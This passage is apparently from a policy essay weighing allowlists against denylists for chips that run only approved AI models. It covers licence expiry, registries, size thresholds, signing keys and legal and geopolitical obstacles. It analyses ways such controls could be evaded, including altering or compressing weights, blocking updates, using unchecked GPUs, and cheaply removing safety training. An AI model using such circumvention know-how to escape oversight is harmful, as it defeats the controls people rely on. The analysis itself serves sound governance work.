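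Some of the researchers who broke the PlayStation 3's protection thought it had lasted so long because Sony let people run Linux on the console. In their view, the most skilled console attackers want to run their own software and have little interest in piracy, but pirates then use what they publish. Sony removed Linux in April 2010, and the protection failed that December. The Xbox One fits the same pattern, since its developer mode lets hobbyists run their own programs.

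The argument is plausible, but a handful of devices is too little evidence to settle it. The Xbox One also had better hardware defences than its predecessors, and most of its games were available on PCs, where they were easier to pirate. Sony had removed Linux in response to an attack that was already under way.

Developer access can also weaken an allowlist directly. Apple gives companies certificates that let them sign apps for their own staff without review. In January 2019 it emerged that Facebook and Google had used theirs to distribute data-gathering apps to the public. Apple revoked both certificates, which stopped those apps and also disabled the companies' internal apps, including Facebook's staff transport app, until Apple restored access a day or so later. Pirates had also obtained such certificates and used them to distribute altered versions of popular apps.

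This suggests that a developer mode on AI chips would keep many capable people from attacking the check, but only if the mode were good enough for their work. Microsoft could offer a mode on the Xbox One that ran hobbyists' programs but not commercial games. A mode that runs researchers' models but not banned ones is much harder to build, because both reach the chip as unsigned weights.

Apple's app review is also the largest example of a central authority approving other people's software. Apple said it reviewed about 6.1 million submissions in 2022, with a team of more than 500. If each reviewer worked 1,600 hours that year, they would have had about eight minutes per submission. With the help of automated checks, that is enough to catch many fraudulent apps, but the light safety review assumed earlier would take eight hours per model. Apple can also remove an app from sale when users complain,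 whereas a model's dangerous ability might never come to anyone's notice through a complaint.

### Copy protection on discs

Digital rights management (DRM) uses cryptography to control copying and playback. Scher calls it the closest precedent for restricting chips to approved models and says its record is poor. Film discs are the best example because their designers planned from the start to revoke compromised players.

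DVDs appeared in 1996 with an encryption system called CSS. Each licensed make of player had its own secret key, and every disc carried about 400 encrypted copies of the key to its film, one for each possible player key. If a player's key leaked, the studios could leave the copy for that player off future discs. In October 1999, about three years after DVDs appeared, programmers published software that decrypted them with a key from one carelessly protected player. The studios could have revoked that key, but CSS was so weak that other people worked out many of the remaining keys within weeks. Revoking them all would have stopped ordinary customers' players from playing new discs.

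Its successor for high-definition discs, AACS, had strong encryption and a much better way of revoking players. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech had published the underlying method in 2001. It arranges all *N* players as the leaves of a tree and gives each player keys for many overlapping groups. To revoke *r* players, a new disc carries its key encrypted only for groups that together include everybody else, and this never takes more than

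2*r* − 1

entries. Revoking 1,000 players takes at most 1,999 entries, whether the world contains a million players or a billion. Each player has to store ½(log₂*N*)² + ½log₂*N* + 1 keys, which comes to 466 for about a billion players.

The protection failed even though the mathematics behind it worked. The first players went on sale in 2006, and by December of that year someone had published a program for decrypting discs. In February 2007 another person extracted a key that opened every disc then on the market. The licensing body revoked the software player at fault, and its lawful users had to install an update before they could play new films. The first discs with the revised list came out in May 2007, and a key for those was public within about a week.

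Even a perfect revocation would not have protected films already released, because revocation affects only discs pressed afterwards. It cannot change discs already sold or copies already decrypted. A late entry in a model registry, by contrast, would also block old copies of the model.

Peter Biddle and three colleagues at Microsoft had explained in 2003 why they expected such systems to fail. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* assumes that some users will be able to copy any widely distributed work, that users will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link users to one another. Protection therefore has to defeat even the most skilled customers. If a million people buy a film and one in 100,000 can remove the protection, ten people can do it, and any one of them can supply everyone else. They concluded that sellers would do better to compete with the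 illegal copies on price and convenience, which is roughly what legal streaming services later did.

The developer of an open model has already released an unprotected copy, so no skilled customer has to break the protection first. The remaining option is to stop devices from running the model. A denylist is as vulnerable as a film's copy protection, because one skilled customer can alter a listed model so that it no longer matches the list, then share it with everyone. An allowlist would still block the altered model, so that customer would also have to publish a way to defeat the chip.

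From February 2012, the licence for Blu-ray players required them to detect Cinavia, an inaudible mark in a film's soundtrack that survives copying and even recording with a microphone. A player that finds the mark in an unauthorised copy mutes the sound. Detection worked fairly well, and for years there was no simple way to remove the mark without harming the sound. But people with unauthorised copies mostly played them on computers or other devices that did not check for the mark. GPUs without such a check would allow the same workaround for as long as enough of them remained in use.

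Like films, models are data that one person can copy for everyone. But the comparison overstates how easily people could evade a list of models, for two reasons. First, any cheap device can play a film, while the largest models need several data-centre chips. Second, an illegal copy of a film is identical to the original, whereas altering a model to escape a fingerprint may damage the abilities the user wanted. Neither difference matters much for small models.

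### What official guidance tells organisations to do

Organisations have long faced the same choice for programs on their own computers. Antivirus software traditionally uses a denylist of known malware signatures. Application allowlisting, also called application control, lets only approved programs run.

NIST's guide to the subject, Special Publication 800-167 (2015), describes several ways to identify a program. Its name or location is simple to use but can be faked easily. A hash is exact, but someone must enter a new one after every update. A rule based on the publisher's signature still works after updates, but it also admits old, vulnerable versions that the same publisher signed. BlackLotus exploited this weakness in Secure Boot. NIST considers a combination of signatures and hashes the most accurate, but acknowledges that maintaining it can be a heavy burden.

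According to the guide, allowlisting suits centrally managed computers with a consistent set of programs. The guide advises organisations to strongly consider it if security matters more to them than unrestricted use and they have staff to manage it. By that standard, a company server that runs the same few models for months is a good candidate, and a researcher's workstation is a poor one.

Later guidance has moved further towards allowlists. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 sets rules for companies that handle sensitive US government information. Its 2020 revision let them choose between forbidding listed programs and permitting only listed ones. The May 2024 revision removed the first option. Australia's Essential Eight, a set of basic defences that the Australian Signals Directorate updated in November 2023, also includes letting only approved programs run. At the upper two of its three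 levels, organisations must also block legitimate programs that Microsoft lists as useful for getting round the allowlist.

The numbers behind this preference are different for AI models. The testing institute AV-TEST has for years registered several hundred thousand new malicious or unwanted programs a day, while a typical office uses a few hundred good ones, so it is far easier to list the good ones. People added about 2,500 public models a day to Hugging Face in early 2026, and most of those are probably harmless. An afternoon could be enough for a single organisation to list the models it uses. But if an authority had to list the models everybody uses, its allowlist would be longer than a denylist.

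NIST also advises organisations to start in a monitoring mode, in which the software records what it would have blocked but lets everything run. This reveals forgotten programs before the software starts blocking them. An authority could introduce governed chips in the same way and correct many false refusals before they caused harm. But it would need reports of which models people were running on their own chips, and the firms that chose open models to keep their work private would be the least willing to send those reports.

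## Could the two lists be combined, and who would keep them?

An authority that signs models will eventually sign one that proves dangerous, so an allowlist needs a way to withdraw approvals. The authority can put an expiry date on each licence and decline to renew it. It can also keep a registry of cancelled licences, which is a small denylist inside the allowlist. This registry would be much simpler than a list of banned models because it would contain only licence numbers. Altering a cancelled model's weights would not help anyone run it, because the altered copy would have no licence.

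### Withdrawing an approval

Suppose the authority approves a trillion-weight model on 1 January for one year, and on 1 March testers find that it can plan serious cyberattacks. If the authority relies on expiry alone, every governed chip can run the model for another ten months. If it also keeps a registry, chips that install the next update will refuse the model within days. A chip that stays offline, or whose owner withholds the update, can still run the model until the licence expires.

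Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block any message telling it to stop. An owner could block a registry update in the same way. A chip with an expiring licence needs a new message to keep running the model, so an owner who blocks messages only loses the use of the model.

Shorter licences reduce the delay. If someone discovers a danger at a random point in a licence's term, the model keeps running for half the term on average, which is six months for a one-year licence and 45 days for a 90-day one. But a laboratory that kept its chips offline would have to bring in new 90-day licences four times a year, and a missed delivery would stop harmless models too. The chips would also need a trustworthy source for the date. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024),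 an early memo on the flexHEG design, proposes a real-time clock protected by the chip's tamper detection.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip with an expired licence could fall back on simple rules allowing small clusters or certain tasks that nobody can later forbid. A hospital that missed a renewal could then keep its smaller models running. However, the authority could never withdraw a model it had permanently allowed.

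### Free use below a threshold

One way to combine the lists is to apply the denylist to small models and the allowlist to large ones. The firmware would go through these steps:

1. It adds up the weights held by all the linked chips.
2. If the total is below the threshold, it searches the registry of banned models and runs the model unless it finds a match.
3. If the total is above the threshold, it demands a licence, makes sure that the authority has not cancelled it, and hashes the weights.

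With a threshold of 100 gigabytes, the software firm could retrain its eight-billion-weight assistant every Monday without asking anyone, because it takes up only 16 gigabytes. The trillion-weight model, at 500 gigabytes, would need a licence, and so would every fine-tuned version of it. The threshold would also cover the largest open models that Chinese laboratories released in early 2026.

An owner might compress a large model to get under the threshold. A model with a trillion weights would have to be cut to 0.8 bits per weight to fit into 100 gigabytes, which would probably ruin it. A model with 400 billion weights would fit at 2 bits per weight and might remain useful.

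A threshold based on ability would match the danger better, but a chip can't measure ability, so the authority would have to test each model. The chip would still need a default for untested models, and it would be enforcing an ordinary allowlist if it refused them or an ordinary denylist if it ran them.

A size threshold will protect less as small models improve. In 2022 Google's PaLM needed 540 billion weights to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Two years later Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so with 3.8 billion. Gomes cites a similar trend in price, with the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 falling more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

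If the size needed for some ability shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that now takes *S* gigabytes will fit under a threshold of *T* gigabytes after

*t* = ln(*S*/*T*) / ln *r* years.

If the model size needed for a given capability halves every year, a model as capable as a 500-gigabyte one would fit under a 100-gigabyte threshold in 2.3 years. At the rate of shrinkage from PaLM to Phi-3-mini, about twelvefold a year, it would take only eight months. The slower rate may be more realistic, because the ability to plan a long cyberattack is probably harder to fit into a small model than the ability to pass an exam.

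The authority could lower the threshold in a firmware update. But at 10 gigabytes, the firm's assistant would need a licence every Monday, and the authority would face much of the queue that makes a strict allowlist so burdensome. If it left the threshold alone, the denylist would be the only check on a growing number of dangerous models, and people can evade the denylist by altering the weights.

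Gomes identifies a similar gap in European law. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the most dangerous modifications take hardly any computation. He cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

### Letting developers sign their own derivatives

The authority could reduce its queue by letting approved developers sign models, much as Microsoft lets Linux distributions sign their own boot programs. No published proposal seems to describe this for models, but it could work as follows:

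1. A developer proves its identity to the authority and accepts responsibility for whatever it signs. The authority issues a certificate containing the developer's public key, the models it may modify and an expiry date.
2. The developer fine-tunes one of those models, hashes the result and signs a licence with its own key.
3. The chip verifies the certificate with the authority's key and the licence with the developer's key, then hashes the weights.
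4. If the model proves dangerous, the authority cancels its licence. If the developer was dishonest, the authority cancels the certificate, and every model signed under it stops running.

The software firm could sign each Monday's assistant itself and keep its customers' letters private. The laboratory that made the trillion-weight model could sign its own updates and quantised copies. A bank that wanted to fine-tune the model would need its own certificate or the laboratory's signature. If the laboratory were accountable for the bank's version, it would want to examine that version before signing, so the bank might have to show its weights to the laboratory instead of an official.

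The chip could not tell whether a signed file came from an approved model, so the authority would have to audit developers. If it examined 2% of the roughly 71,200 Qwen derivatives that appear each year, it would need about seven reviewers, instead of the 356 needed to examine them all. But a developer who signed one stripped model would have a 98% chance of escaping the audit. If the developer signed 50, the chance that auditors would examine at least one would still be only 64%, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64.

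If cheating has a 2% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed 50 times the gain to make it unprofitable. The bank has that much to lose, because cancelling its certificate would stop all its models. A shell company created to sign a single model would lose almost nothing, so the authority might demand a large deposit or a record of past work, which would favour established companies over hobbyists.

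### Who would hold the signing key?

Under either combination, somebody still controls the authority's key. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could exert great power over how people use the chips with very few resources. Each likely keeper of the key has different reasons to misuse that power.

| Keeper | Likely abuse | How outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Favouring its own models or its largest customers | Rivals wait longer for approval, or their models run only on other makers' chips |
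| One government | Banning models for their politics or country of origin | Bans appear without test results or follow diplomatic disputes |
| A group of states | Protecting members' companies and excluding others | Approvals follow nationality, or a dissenting member objects publicly |
| An independent body | Yielding to its funders or to the companies its testers come from | A public log shows that it treated similar models differently |

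Nvidia would be the most convenient keeper for its own chips, since it already signs the firmware. But it also publishes models, and a government could privately pressure it. Any other keeper would depend on Nvidia to write firmware that accepted the keeper's key.

Courts and elections restrain a government, but a licence that names particular chips would let it target one user. For example, the government could let a newspaper's licence lapse, and only the newspaper would see the effect. Petrie and colleagues note that a rule applied to all chips makes such arbitrary treatment harder. An authority could therefore name particular chips only in licences for secret models and make every other licence valid on all chips.

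A group of states could share control by requiring several signatures. Petrie and colleagues consider licences signed by any one state, by a majority or by all of them. If an approval needs *k* signatures from *n* states, *k* states must cooperate to approve a dangerous model, while any *n* − *k* + 1 states can block a harmless one. For example, if four of five states must sign, any two could block a model.

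Expiring licences make that veto more dangerous. If every renewal needed every state's signature, one state could eventually stop all licensed models by refusing to sign. The group could avoid this by renewing licences automatically unless enough members signed a cancellation. If additions to a denylist had to be unanimous, each state could protect its own companies' models from a ban.

Petrie and colleagues argue that requiring several major states to approve each rule would make it hard for any one of them to pursue its own political goals. The requirement protects people less when governments share a goal, such as suppressing tools that help users avoid surveillance.

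Gomes argues that governing AI will probably require an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body could publish every licence, cancellation and ban in a log that nobody can change without being detected. Web browsers already use this method. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has rejected new website certificates that are missing from public logs. A governed chip could likewise require proof that a licence is in the log. If the log were a Merkle tree with two million entries, the proof would take 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

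A public log would expose a secret approval, because the licence would not work without an entry. But an authority could still ignore an application without leaving a record, so the log would have to include applications and deadlines too. The log would also give criminals a list of models that experts consider dangerous. Publishing only hashes would not prevent this, since anyone can hash a public file and look for the result in the log.

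The log cannot correct a mistake, so the body would also need an appeals panel. If a registry update blocked the firm's assistant, the panel could issue a temporary licence within a day and decide the case later. Kramer's objection to central licensing would still apply. On his blog, andrekramermsc, he warns that central control may simply move the alignment problem (the difficulty of making AI act as people intend) into the institutions in charge.

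### Censorship and the law on speech

Governments already judge AI models by political standards. China's rules for AI services offered to the public, in force since August 2023, require the services' output to uphold "core socialist values". A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. Those rules cover services offered to the public and government purchases, but a check on the chip could extend similar standards to models people run on their own computers.

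Engineers could try to prevent this by permanently limiting which rules the firmware accepts. Petrie and colleagues think this would be difficult, because the permanent layer would have to be correct from the start and define precisely what counts as abuse. They add that the people in power might not agree to such limits. A safer option is a chip that can prove what it has run but gives no one a way to impose rules or force updates. Such a chip would give governments little new power to coerce its owner, but it would not stop the owner from running banned models.

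In the United States, an allowlist might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing regime to include First Amendment protections either way.

Appeals courts have ruled both for and against people who wanted to publish computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not make the mathematician Daniel Bernstein obtain a licence before publishing an encryption program, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. People can read source code, but hardly anyone can read weights, so a court might find a case about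 weights closer to the DVD case.

Users could claim a right to receive a model that their chips block, even though the block doesn't stop anyone from publishing it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Banning Chinese models because of their political answers would invite comparison with that law.

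The same year, in a case about film censorship, the court held that a censor must decide quickly, obtain prompt review by a judge and bear the burden of proof. A denylist would fit those rules fairly well, since the authority has to justify each ban, but an allowlist would fit them badly because the developer has to show that a model is safe. Putting that burden on the developer is one of an allowlist's main attractions as a safety measure. However, a court might not apply the film rules to a licence that depended only on what a model could do.

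### Nvidia, Washington and Beijing

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia opposes built-in switches, which it calls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 and could unlock with stored keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, because only a 16-bit checksum protected the data needed for that access.

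The comparison is only partly fair. A model check could have a public design and make its decision on the chip, with no secret way in. But Nvidia's warning about single points of failure applies to the authority's signing key, and an expiring licence is a kind of off-switch. Splitting a key between agencies may also achieve little. With the Clipper Chip, two federal agencies each held half of every unlocking key, but both belonged to the same government.

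Nvidia did accept optional software under the customer's control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it had described its Fleet Intelligence tool as an agent that customers install themselves. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool verifies where chips are and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

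The tool is therefore no longer optional for those companies, but it only reports on chips and cannot disable them. Nvidia also signalled that it was open to government limits on chip exports, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls a notable shift. Being open to export limits is still far from accepting firmware that blocks a customer's model.

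Washington's interest in built-in controls has so far centred on location. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location checks on advanced chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chip Security Act, still not law in early December 2026, would allow inventory monitoring instead of location tracking, Eastland reports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the act and two related bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

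The version that a House committee passed in March would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse of the chips, according to Asianet Newsable. That study could cover stronger controls, although there is no sign in the reports that Congress has a list of models in mind.

Beijing has objected even to the possibility of built-in controls. Fortune (2025) reported that its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that someone could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely, and that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features.

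China's more recent complaints are about trade. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July 2026 China's Washington embassy said it "firmly reject[s]" adding the chip bills to the defence bill. In November the foreign ministry described a new American rule on access to AI chips as economic coercion, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Neither statement mentions lists of models, but a government that summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking would be very unlikely to accept firmware that enforced an American list.

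To overcome such distrust, Petrie and colleagues would let rival states take sample chips apart to confirm that they match the published design. In their model, states would keep to a broader agreement on AI development if a state that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and states do not value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. A state with its own chip industry could still leave the agreement gradually.

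Without an agreement, the United States and China would probably keep separate lists, if they adopted lists at all. A model that one of them banned could still run on the other's chips, and a country that made no AI chips would have to accept the list of whichever supplier it bought from.
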